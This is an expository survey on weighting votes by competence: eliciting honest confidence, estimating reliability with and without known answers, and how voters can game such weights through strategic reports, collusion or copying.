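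The quadratic score makes honesty optimal only for people who care about nothing but their average payment. Somebody who dislikes risk will move their claim towards 0.5, where the payment is the same whether they are right or wrong. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) removes this problem by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of 0.84, for example, becomes an 84% chance of winning. Since the only two results are winning and not winning, anybody who prefers a better chance of winning should report honestly, however they feel about risk.

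Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report probabilities honestly in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a random draw had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked them to state that probability. An honest participant only had to repeat the number. The quadratic score set each student's chance of winning $8. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment.

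When the students saw figures for how each possible report would affect their chance of winning, 41.5% of their reports were false. When they were told only that honesty gave them the best chance, 21.7% were false. For probabilities other than one half, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. In the version with figures, the false reports differed from the given probability by 0.167 on average and tended to err towards one half. In another version, students saw their chances of winning only after each round, and the rate of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds.

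Danz and colleagues attribute this to the incentives themselves. A student who knows that the probability is 0.8 has an 84% chance of winning by reporting 0.8 and an 83% chance by reporting 0.7. The false report lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Some students said they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. The students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported. A calculator showing the overall chance of winning reduced false reports only to 32.5%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, a reanalysis of the original data, confirms the bias towards the centre.

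A voter who makes an error of this size, claiming a competence of 0.7 instead of 0.8, loses 39% of their log-odds weight. This can change the group's decision because only some people in this experiment misreported, whereas shrinking every weight by the same proportion would change nothing.

The results suggest telling voters that honesty is in their interest and giving the formula only to those who ask for it. In the version without figures, the students could request the details at the end, and one of the 60 did. This approach may not work for long with voters who take part repeatedly, since feedback alone distorted the reports. Where voters have no stake in the decision, payment may be unnecessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes how Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared paid methods with simple unpaid questions and found that the paid methods'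 theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

### Confidence in general and on one question

Even an honest voter needs to know whether the organiser is asking for general competence ("how often are you right about such questions?") or confidence on the question at hand ("how likely is it that you are right this time?"). In the signal model the two are equal, because all of a voter's signals are equally strong. In practice people find some questions easier than others, so their confidence on a single question can be more useful to the organiser than their general competence.

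Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, calculate how much more accurate a group can be when it weights votes by confidence in each answer instead of general competence. Take three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time. Weights based on general competence are equal, so the group uses simple majority. If the voters cannot tell which of their answers are more likely to be right, confidence adds nothing, and the group is right 78.4% of the time. At the other extreme, each voter knows the answer to 40% of the questions and knows that they are guessing on the rest. Their general competence is still 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the group is now wrong only if all three are guessing and the resulting guess is wrong, which has a probability of 0.6³ × 0.5 = 0.108, so its accuracy is 89.2%. If the evidence has bell-shaped noise, a more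 typical assumption for judgements about what people see, the group's accuracy is 82%.

These figures assume perfect calibration, meaning that voters who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. People estimate their general ability badly, as earlier sections described, but several experiments suggest that they can judge how confident to be on a single question well enough to help a group.

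In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person decided alone which display contained that patch, and if they disagreed, the pair discussed it until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, the rate at which their answers improved as the contrast increased. In the first experiment, which had 15 pairs whose members were similarly sensitive, the pairs did better than their better members did alone.

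Two further experiments separated the effect of sharing confidence from that of knowing track records. In one, 14 pairs could exchange only their choices, though they learned the right answer after every trial. These pairs did no better than the better member of each pair. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they still outperformed the better member of each pair. For these pairs, talking about how sure they were on each trial was more useful than finding out who was usually right.

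Bahrami and colleagues also found that working together can hurt when one member of a pair is much less sensitive than the other. Their data fit a model in which a pair's sensitivity is the sum of its members' sensitivities divided by √2. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together, but if one of them has a sensitivity of only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92 and the better member should decide alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker member's sensitivity is about 40% of the better member's. To test this, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one member's display in some trials. The benefit of working together disappeared, and most pairs below the 40% mark did worse than their better member. Log-odds weights based on independent, calibrated confidence could never make a pair do worse in this way, because a voter with poor evidence would report low confidence and get little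 weight. The pairs therefore seem to have given the weaker member's confidence too much weight. Nobody had told the members with added noise that their display was worse, so they may not have known to be less confident.

In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) applied the log-odds formula itself to stated confidence. They divided 21 students into seven groups of three. Each student watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks, decided whether it came from a fair coin or one that favoured red 60 to 40, and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%. The same coin generated a different sequence for each student in a group, which kept their errors independent. Each group then discussed the evidence and gave a joint answer. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was the more likely one given all the disks.

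Over 12 trials, simple majority would have been correct 66.7% of the time. Log-odds weights based on stated confidence would have raised that to 76.2%, which the groups also reached by talking. The 9.5-point gap is probably larger than an organiser should expect elsewhere, because the researchers designed half the trials so that one well-informed student ought to overrule the other two. The study also had only seven groups.

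The students' confidence correlated at 0.73 with the confidence that the disks justified, but on average they reported about 55% when the evidence justified 50%, and about 86% when it justified 90%. Reporting 55% gives a voter who is merely guessing a weight of 0.201 instead of 0. One such voter hardly matters, but in a large group many guessers could together outweigh somebody who knows the answer. Discussion did not produce ideal weights either. In the researchers' full model, a student at 90% counted about three times as much as one at 60%, whereas log-odds weights would make the ratio 5.4. The evidence for this smaller gap was weak, because a simpler model without it did just as well once the researchers accounted for the number of parameters.

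Confidence is less useful when the questions are misleading. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better Than One and Why?*, paired up people who had answered separately and, for each question, took the answer of the more confident member. This rule reproduced the advantage of two heads over one without any discussion. For two voters it is the same as log-odds weighting, since the larger weight always wins. But Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, found that people are more confident in the answer most people give, whether or not it is right. The rule therefore outperformed the better member of the pair on questions that the majority answered correctly, but lowered accuracy on questions that the majority got wrong.

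Votes on such questions are not conditionally independent, because the same misleading clue affects everybody. Weighting votes by confidence then strengthens the shared mistake. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist whose comments on the 2012 study appeared in The Psychologist, asked whether any cues show in advance that a question will mislead the crowd. If so, the organiser should follow the least confident person on those questions. Stated confidence cannot be that cue, because people who share a misconception may feel as sure as people who know the answer.

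## Estimating reliability from questions with known answers

An organiser who doubts what voters say about their own competence can instead count how often each voter is right on questions of the same kind with known answers. These can be past decisions or a test written for the purpose. If a voter got k out of m right, the obvious estimate of their competence is k/m, and the log-odds formula then gives a weight of ln(k/(m − k)).

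A record of this kind removes the effect of overconfidence, but luck affects the estimate. A voter with a competence of 0.7 gets 14 out of 20 questions right on average, but the standard error of the estimated competence is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. Estimates one standard error below and above the true value, 0.6 and 0.8, give weights of 0.41 and 1.39, compared with the correct weight of 0.85. About one such voter in five will score below 12 or above 16 and get a weight outside this range. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

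The best voters' weights are the hardest to estimate. With 20 questions, the standard error for a competence of 0.9 is only 0.07, but the log-odds curve is so steep there that the standard error of the weight is roughly 0.75, compared with 0.49 for a competence of 0.7. On ten questions, a voter with a competence of 0.9 has a 35% chance of a perfect score, which would make their estimated weight infinite.

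### Three ways to turn a score into a weight

Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, compare three rules. The plug-in rule, just described, treats k/m as if it were the true competence. A more cautious rule uses k/m − ½ as the weight. This is half the linear weight 2q − 1, with k/m in place of q, so it leads to the same decisions. It is roughly proportional to the log-odds weight when competence is near one half, and it never exceeds ½.

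The third rule is Bayesian. The organiser starts with a prior, a guess at how competences vary among voters before anyone takes the test. Berend and Kontorovich use a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. These act like a right answers and b wrong answers that every voter has to begin with. After the test, the probability that the voter will get the next question right is (a + k)/(a + b + m), and the log-odds of this probability are

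ln((a + k)/(b + m − k)).

With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every competence between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

| Correct answers | Plug-in | Estimate minus one half | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 0.50 | 2.40 |

Only the ratios within a column affect decisions. Under the plug-in rule, a voter with a perfect score overrules any number of voters who each made one mistake. Under the Bayesian rule, two voters who each scored 9 out of 10 together outweigh one who scored 10 out of 10.

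Berend and Kontorovich prove that if the competences follow the prior, no other rule using the same scores and votes makes fewer errors on average than the Bayesian one. Under the same condition, the estimates are also right on average in the strict sense that Bai and colleagues require.

The choice of prior can matter more than the choice of formula. A uniform prior implies that half of all voters do worse than a coin toss, which few organisers believe. Suppose competences average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, or roughly a = 58 and b = 25. A voter who gets 18 out of 20 right then has a weight of ln(76/27) = 1.03, compared with 1.85 under the uniform prior and 2.20 under the plug-in rule. In such a group, most of the variation in scores on a 20-question test is luck, and a voter who scores 0.10 above average typically has a competence only 0.02 above average. The test would need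 about 83 questions for real differences in competence to account for half the variation. An organiser can estimate the spread of competences by checking how much more the scores vary than they would from luck alone.

Weights also help less when voters are similarly accurate. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, compares upper bounds on the error rates of log-odds weighting and simple majority. For judges slightly better than chance, weighting's advantage in these bounds is proportional to the number of judges times the variance of their accuracies.

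### Simulations with five voters

Berend and Kontorovich simulated committees of five in 100,000 trials, giving every voter the same number of test questions. In one experiment the competences were 0.5025, 0.5074, 0.7368, 0.7728 and 0.9997, so the fifth voter should decide alone. But even when the competences are known exactly, weights of q − ½ let the third and fourth voters together match or outweigh the fifth. Those two are both wrong at once about 6% of the time, so the group's error rate is about 0.06 instead of 0.0003. Berend and Kontorovich chose these competences to make this gap as large as possible, and they conjecture that it never exceeds 1/16 for any committee.

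With very few questions, the cautious rule still beat the plug-in rule, and the Bayesian rule (with a uniform prior) beat both. With about 13 or more questions per voter, the plug-in rule did best. After three questions, the fourth voter has a 46% chance of a perfect score, which would give them an infinite weight that only the fifth voter should have. After 13 questions, this chance is below 4%.

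In the other experiment, the computer drew all five competences uniformly between 0 and 1 in each trial. The Bayesian rule was necessarily best at every test length because its prior was exactly right. The plug-in rule needed about 60 questions to overtake the cautious rule, which surprised the researchers. Infinite weights probably explain part of the delay. When voters with infinite weights disagree, the plug-in rule gives no answer, and Berend and Kontorovich count this as an error. A voter gets an infinite weight by answering all m questions right or all of them wrong. Under a uniform prior, the chance of this is 2/(m + 1), which is 14% for 13 questions and 3% for 60.

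A real organiser would rarely have a prior as accurate as the one in the second experiment, or a voter as exceptional as the fifth voter in the first experiment. The safest conclusion is that the Bayesian rule suits short tests, and that the differences between the rules shrink as tests get longer.

### Why the guarantee needs thousands of questions

Berend and Kontorovich also prove how many questions are enough for the plug-in weights to be close to the true ones. For n voters, the condition on each voter with a competence q of at least one half is

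m × (1 − q) ≥ 3 × ln(4n/f) ÷ t², where t = (√(4u + 1) − 1)/4.

Here u is the largest error the organiser will tolerate in any weight, and f is the chance of exceeding it. For five voters who each have a competence of 0.8, with u = 0.5 and f = 0.05, t is 0.183 and the right-hand side is 537. Dividing by 0.2 gives about 2,700 questions for each voter.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the committee's error rate is below 90%. Five equally weighted voters, each with a competence of 0.8, are wrong about 6% of the time.

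The proof covers every possible case, while the simulations measure average results. The proof requires all five weights to be accurate at once, and it uses inequalities that hold for any competence but are loose for most. A normal approximation suggests that about 165 questions would keep all five weights within 0.5 of the truth with the same probability. The proof then assumes that all the remaining errors favour the wrong alternative. The right alternative's average lead in total weight is 5 × 0.6 × 1.386 = 4.16, and five errors of 0.5 would reduce it by 2.5. In practice, some errors cancel out, and most of the others don't change the decision because the same coalitions still win. The bound would be loose even if the competences were known, because the corresponding theorem guarantees only an error rate below 0.35.

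An organiser cannot check the condition because it depends on the true competences. Berend and Kontorovich therefore offer a second guarantee based on the observed scores. The organiser estimates the committee's reliability from the scores and uses the plug-in weights only if the estimate is high enough. The chance that the committee passes this check and then decides wrongly is at most f, but f must be at least the sum of 1/√m over the voters. For five voters and f = 0.05, each voter would have to answer 10,000 questions. Even then, a committee with competences of 0.8 would almost never pass, so the organiser would fall back on the cautious rule.

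An organiser can keep estimating competences during real voting by learning after each question which voters were right and updating the weights. Liu and Etesami (2025) study this approach in *Online Mixture of Experts*. Their algorithm solves an optimisation problem instead of applying the log-odds formula, so it can handle more than two alternatives. For each voter's competence, it uses an estimate at the upper end of what the record allows. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average accuracy lost through not knowing the competences shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows. In a test with nine language models answering school mathematics problems, the learned weights reached an accuracy of 0.927, the best possible for that group. The optimisation considers every combination of right and wrong voters, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra voter, so the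 method suits only small groups. Traders' wealth in a market can serve as a similar running record, as a later section explains.

### When the record misleads

Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck on a voter's score, but the score is still misleading if the questions are unlike the decision being voted on. A voter may be right 90% of the time about facts that anyone can look up and only 60% of the time about whether a new product will sell. A longer test of facts would estimate the 90% more precisely, but the organiser needs the 60% to weight that voter's vote on a new product.

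Past decisions are closer to the real question, but the ones with known answers may not be representative. A bank's credit committee finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have done so. A member's estimated reliability therefore doesn't reflect any skill at spotting sound applicants whom the others turn down. Easy questions may also have been settled sooner than hard ones, which would make everyone look more reliable than they are.

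A voter's competence can also change. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.8 halfway through 40 questions, the full record gives an estimate of about 0.7, which is 0.1 too low, so the organiser should use only the last 20 answers. But if competence rises only from 0.70 to 0.75, the full record gives the better estimate on average, because doubling the number of questions removes more error than the outdated answers add. The organiser has to guess how fast competence changes before deciding how much of the record to keep.

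Many organisations have only a handful of resolved questions, so in a large group some voters will probably have good records by luck. If 100 voters answer ten questions by tossing coins, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. The Bayesian rule with a uniform prior would give that voter a weight of at least 1.61.

An organiser may also have to use the same few questions to find out which voters share their errors. The organiser could record how often A was right for each complete pattern of votes, without assuming independence, but five voters produce 32 patterns and ten produce 1,024. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) compares such tables with methods based on each judge's separate reliability, for panels of language models. Adding a judge can add information, but it also increases the number of labelled cases needed to fit and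 check the weights. On real benchmarks, the methods based on separate reliability often captured most of the useful information. In controlled and partly artificial tests where the judges' answers interacted, tables of complete patterns became worthwhile once most patterns had occurred often enough.

### Answering to gain influence

Suppose a voter wants as much weight as possible, and their weight depends only on how many test questions they get right. They should answer honestly, because choosing the alternative they think more likely to be correct gives them the best chance of a high score. But if the record consists of real decisions, a voter can build up weight by judging routine questions well, then use it to push a preferred alternative on an important question. A record of nine right answers in ten doesn't show how a person will vote when they have a stake in the outcome.

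Negative weights allow a different kind of manipulation. If the organiser reverses the votes of people who are usually wrong, a hostile voter can fail the test on purpose and then vote for the right alternative, so that the organiser counts the vote for the wrong one. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anyone whose estimated competence is below one half. This also prevents the organiser from reversing the votes of honest voters who did badly on the test by chance. A voter with a competence of 0.7 has about a 5% chance of getting four or fewer questions out of ten right.

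Voters can also have reason to answer dishonestly when they compete for influence. A voter who is one point behind the leader with one question left can catch up only by answering differently from the leader, whatever they believe. The distortion is greater when participants report probabilities and the organiser follows only the best scorer. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can never win, even though her forecast is the best. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1 instead.

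Real contestants have noticed this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to forecast college basketball games on the data science platform Kaggle. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy for everyone.

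Their remedy is a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on how far their score exceeds the others' average. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. In an ordinary contest, the first expects a 20% chance of winning by being honest and an 80% chance by reporting more than 0.9. In the lottery, with the quadratic score, honesty gives the first forecaster a 50.5% chance and a report of 0.95 gives 49.4%. Exaggerating no longer helps, but the result is close to a coin toss, so the organiser needs many events before the better forecaster is likely to win overall.

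Frongillo and colleagues reduce that number for large groups by accepting reports that are only approximately honest. The organiser picks a winner with probability proportional to exp(η × total score), where η is a small number. No single report then changes anyone's chances very much, and every report that differs from the forecaster's belief by more than 4η is worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. They conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number of events needed only by a constant factor, but the constant in their bounds is large. Suppose an organiser choosing among five forecasters wants to be 95% sure that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best, where accuracy is 1 minus the average squared difference between belief and true probability. About 920 events are enough if everyone is honest and the organiser picks the top scorer, whereas the bound for strategic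 forecasters under the randomised rule is about 106,000.

For weighted voting, this suggests letting weights rise gradually with the score instead of giving the top scorers all the influence. Under the plug-in rule, weights rise abruptly at the top of the scale, where one more right answer can raise a weight from 2.20 to infinity.

### Short tests on each issue

Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes a procedure for groups that have no track record at all. In the Epistemic Shared-Choice Mechanism, the participants write the test themselves:

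1. Each participant writes multiple-choice questions about the issue.
2. Other participants rate the questions for relevance, clarity, bias, accuracy and difficulty, and the organiser drops those with low ratings.
3. Each participant answers a random selection that excludes questions they wrote or reviewed. Wrong answers lose enough points for pure guessing to score zero on average, and a small positive minimum applies.
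4. Each participant votes, and the organiser converts their test score into a weight between fixed limits.

The weight can be the score as a share of the maximum, a power of that share, or a version of the log-odds formula with a small constant added to keep the weight finite. Manfredi uses a constant of 0.01, which limits the log-odds weight to at most ln(1.01/0.01) ≈ 4.6.

Manfredi assumes that votes are sincere and independent, and that test scores approach competence as tests get longer. The last assumption conflicts with the penalty for guessing. In the earlier example, the voter who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest has a competence of 0.7, but an average score of only 0.4 after the penalty. The log-odds version gives that score a weight of −0.40, so it counts a competent person's vote against the alternative they chose. Somebody who only guesses can get a far more negative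 weight, although their vote carries no information. An organiser could fix this by estimating competence as (1 + score)/2, which gives 0.7 here. The versions that use the score or its powers never produce negative weights.

Manfredi proves that when voters differ in competence, bounded weights that rise with competence increase the right alternative's average lead, provided the average weight stays the same. A larger average lead does not always mean more correct decisions. If three voters have competences of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, giving all the weight to the third raises the average lead slightly but lowers accuracy from 0.79 to 0.71, because the weights also make the result more variable. Manfredi acknowledges this gap and relies on numerical calculations for groups of 501 voters and tests of ten questions. These show gains in accuracy mainly when average competence is close to one half,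 and larger gains for the log-odds version. But the calculations assume that scores track competence, use a large-group approximation, and do not simulate how questions are written and reviewed.

Manfredi also does not analyse strategic behaviour. Participants could write questions that their own side finds easy, give low ratings to the other side's questions or share answers. On a proposal to fund a new road, for instance, one side might write questions about traffic and the other about pollution, and the choice between them would shift weight from one side to the other.

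Even an honest and accurate test gives some people more say than others. Nobody's rank is permanent, because everyone takes a test on each issue and can earn a different weight on the next. But people with more education or free time will tend to score higher, and their interests may differ from those of lower scorers. Manfredi concedes that the mechanism does not in itself justify unequal influence, and suggests measuring the inequality so that the group can decide how much to accept. One measure is the sum of the squared shares of the total weight. It is 0.20 for five equal voters and 0.26 for the earlier committee whose weights were 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9. A firm forecasting its sales may find 0.26 acceptable, but citizens voting on a law could reasonably object to any inequality, because the law will bind all of them whatever they scored.

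## Estimating reliability without known answers

Many groups, such as courts and medical panels, may have years of recorded votes without ever learning who was right. These records still contain information about competence, because two people who are usually right must usually agree. An organiser can also estimate competence from voters' opinions of one another, or from their predictions of how others will vote.

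### What three voters' agreements reveal

Write a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and multiply the votes of two people on the same question. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Let c be the average of this product over many questions, and let a = 2q − 1, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for somebody who is never wrong. If voters 1 and 2 err independently, then

c₁₂ = [q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] − [q₁(1 − q₂) + (1 − q₁)q₂] = a₁ × a₂.

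The organiser can observe c₁₂ but needs a₁ and a₂ separately. A third voter supplies two more equations, c₁₃ = a₁a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂a₃, and together they give

a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃.

If three voters have competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, their values of a are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The organiser calculates a₁² = 0.32 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first voter's competence is 0.9. The same method recovers the other two competences.

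The square root could also be −0.8. Voters with competences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree with one another exactly as often, so agreement alone cannot distinguish a good group from one that is usually wrong. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, rule out the negative root by assuming that the average a is positive. They also show that at least three voters must have competences other than 0.5, because otherwise many different sets of competences would produce the same votes.

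The formula needs a long record because it divides by c₂₃, which is small when the comparison voters are weak. After 100 questions, the standard error of c₂₃ in the example is 0.10, larger than its true value of 0.08. About one time in four, the second and third voters will agree on at most half of the questions, and the formula will give no usable answer. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 15,500 questions. Bonald and Combes derive a minimum number of questions that any method needs, and it rises at least sixteenfold when the voters' values of a halve. In *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which also uses groups of three, the bound on the estimation error grows with the fifth power of 1/a for the weakest source.

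In larger groups, each voter can be compared with different sets of others. Bonald and Combes compare each voter with the two others whose votes are most strongly correlated with each other. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) instead places each voter in several groups of three and combines the results into a confidence interval for that voter's reliability.

The average product also does not show whether a voter recognises one answer better than another. The doctor in the first section detected a disease in 90% of the patients who had it and cleared 70% of those who did not. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives formulas that recover both figures, but the results depend on the share of patients who have the disease, which the organiser must know or estimate. If the true share is 20%, an organiser who uses that figure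 gets 90% and 70%. One who wrongly uses 50% gets 66% and 82%, and would conclude that the doctor was better at clearing healthy patients than at finding sick ones. For more than two alternatives, *Vector Prism* (2025), a system for animating drawings, uses a similar formula to weight several labelling methods. It assumes that a method that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong label.

### When agreement comes from copying

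An earlier section showed that shared errors distort the group's decision even when the organiser knows every competence. They also distort estimates of competence. Suppose the third voter in the example copies the second. Then c₂₃ is 1, while c₁₂ and c₁₃ are both 0.32. The formula gives a₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 1, so the best voter's estimated competence falls from 0.9 to 0.66. It also gives a₂² = 0.32 × 1 ÷ 0.32 = 1, and a₃² is the same. The second and third voters therefore appear infallible and get infinite weight, which lowers the group's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70.

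Occasional copying also distorts the estimates. If the third voter copies the second on only one question in ten, the first two voters' estimated competences are 0.79 and 0.78, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.7. The weighted vote then gives the same result as simple majority, with an accuracy of 0.82. Bonald and Combes' way of choosing comparison voters makes this worse, because the most strongly correlated pair in a group may well be two people who copy each other.

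Two voters who want influence can exploit this without knowing anything about the questions. If they follow the same prearranged list of random votes, they always agree with each other and agree with an honest third voter about half the time. The formula then gives estimates in which the two conspirators are always right and the honest voter is right only about half the time.

### Estimating the answers and the competences together

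Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a procedure for medical records that uses all the votes at once. For two alternatives that everyone recognises equally well, it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at each voter's competence, such as the share of questions on which they voted with the majority.
2. For each question, use the resulting log-odds weights to calculate the probability that A is right.
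3. Re-estimate each voter's competence as the average probability that their votes were right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer and each possible mistake. The procedure searches for the competences that make the recorded votes most probable. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011) apply it to voting in *Beyond Condorcet*. They call the end point a skill-evaluation equilibrium because the competences lead to decisions that imply the same competences. An older proposal by Grofman and Feld measures each voter against the majority only once, so the resulting weights may overturn some of the majority decisions used to calculate them.

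In Baharad and colleagues' example, five voters decide ten issues. The table shows how their estimated competences change.

| Voter | True competence | Agreement with the majority | After one update | At equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Fifth | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
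| Correct decisions | | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The fifth voter was right on all ten issues but agreed with the majority on only six, so the first estimate badly underrates them. The fourth voter was wrong nine times, and once their estimated competence falls below one half, their weight becomes negative and their votes count in favour of the third and fifth voters' choices.

Baharad and colleagues also simulated large groups with competences spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only requirement was that a unanimous vote be more likely right than wrong. With 100 issues, simple majority was right about 69% of the time, weighting voters by their agreement with the majority about 90%, and the full procedure 94%. Most of the remaining errors came from trials in which the procedure rated competent voters as incompetent and vice versa, and so got every issue wrong. When competences ranged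 from 0.1 to 1, both simple majority and the full procedure approached certainty as the group grew, but the full procedure needed fewer voters.

Few real groups contain both people who are nearly always right and people who are nearly always wrong, so these simulations make the method look better than it would in practice. Bonald and Combes tested several methods on six sets of answers from online workers, all with known correct answers. On the set with the most answers, simple majority was wrong on 14% of the tasks, their own three-voter method on 3%, and a version of Dawid and Skene's procedure on 6%. On another set, simple majority was wrong on 10%, their method on 38%, and the Dawid and Skene version on 16%. They found clear improvements over simple majority on only two of the six sets, even after removing every worker with fewer than ten answers. They removed those workers because, with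 them included, no method consistently did even as well as simple majority.

An organiser without an answer key could not tell which of these cases applied. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) refitted the model to Dawid and Skene's original data, in which anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. For all but five patients, the model gave one rating a probability close to 1. But the anaesthetists all worked from the same form for each patient, and one of them rated every form three times. The model treats all these ratings as independent, so a misleading form would lead it to give a wrong rating a high probability.

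Baharad and colleagues argue that voters who all want the right decision have no reason to vote strategically under this procedure. Their argument does not rule out manipulation by voters with other aims, such as the two conspirators with their list.

### Judgements by peers

An organiser can ask colleagues who is reliable, and they often have a view, but their ratings are only as good as their own judgement. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) studies this problem with academic peer review in mind, using a model in which judges set the weights of a separate group of voters. A judge cannot see who is right, so the judge rates each voter by how often they would agree. In terms of a, the rating is the judge's value multiplied by the voter's. A judge with a competence of 0.6 therefore rates a voter with a competence of 0.9 at only 0.58.

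Such a judge can still be useful. In Abramowitz and colleagues' example, five voters have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the best rule, the last voter decides alone and the group's accuracy is 0.90, compared with 0.82 under simple majority. The judge with a competence of 0.6 gives the voters weights of 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, and the group's accuracy is 0.898. These weights are all far too small, but they are in the right order and roughly the right proportions. The judge would need a competence above 0.962 to reproduce the best rule exactly.

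If the judge is usually wrong, every good voter gets a negative weight. With a judge who is right with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, the accuracy in this example would be 0.102.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, prove that averaging several judges' weights gives the best possible rule if the geometric mean of their estimated odds is correct for each voter. For example, if one judge puts a voter's odds of being right at 2 to 1 and another at 8 to 1, the average weight is ln 4, which is correct for a competence of 0.8. Averaging does not remove the errors of judges who rate voters by agreement with their own answers, because all such judges underrate every competent voter unless they are perfect themselves.

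Abramowitz and colleagues' simulations suggest that one judge is usually enough. When they drew everyone's competence uniformly between 0.5 and 1, five voters were right 89.7% of the time under simple majority, 93.6% with one judge and 93.7% with ten. A group of six would therefore be right more often with one judge and five voters (93.6%) than with all six voting (89.7%). When competences could fall well below 0.5, though, turning a voter into a judge usually lowered accuracy. The simulated judges also knew their agreement rates exactly, which in practice would take a long record of shared votes.

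If voters rate one another, the organiser has to decide whose ratings to trust. One approach that Abramowitz and Mattei describe weights each rating by the rater's own standing and repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing, much as a search engine ranks web pages by the links between them. This method is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose each voter distributes 100 points, two friends give all of theirs to each other, and everybody else gives the friends at least a few. Each round moves more weight to the friends and returns none to the others, so the friends end up with all of it. Keeping judges and voters separate prevents this kind of trade. If voters know only how the others voted, their ratings add nothing to the agreement record the organiser already has.

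### Delegation as a rating

A voter who delegates their vote is in effect rating the delegate above themselves. Strnad examines delegation in decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely on computer code and make decisions by a vote of their token holders. Strnad's main criticism is that delegating well requires knowing how competent other people are, and often how many votes they already hold.

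Suppose the weak members of the earlier committee, with two strong members at 0.9 and three weak ones at 0.6, know who the strong members are, and each gives their whole vote to one of them. However the three votes are divided, one strong member ends up with a majority and decides alone. Accuracy rises from 0.877 under simple majority to 0.900, but falls short of the 0.927 that the best weights would give, because the committee no longer uses the weak members' judgement when the strong members disagree.

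Strnad prefers partial abstention, in which each member casts only some of their votes. If errors are independent, the weighting is optimal when members cast votes in proportion to their own log-odds weights. With 100 votes each, the strong members would cast all 100 and the weak ones about 18, and accuracy would be 0.927. Members need to agree only on a scale, such as 40 votes per unit of weight, that leaves the best members with enough votes, and they don't have to know each other's competences.

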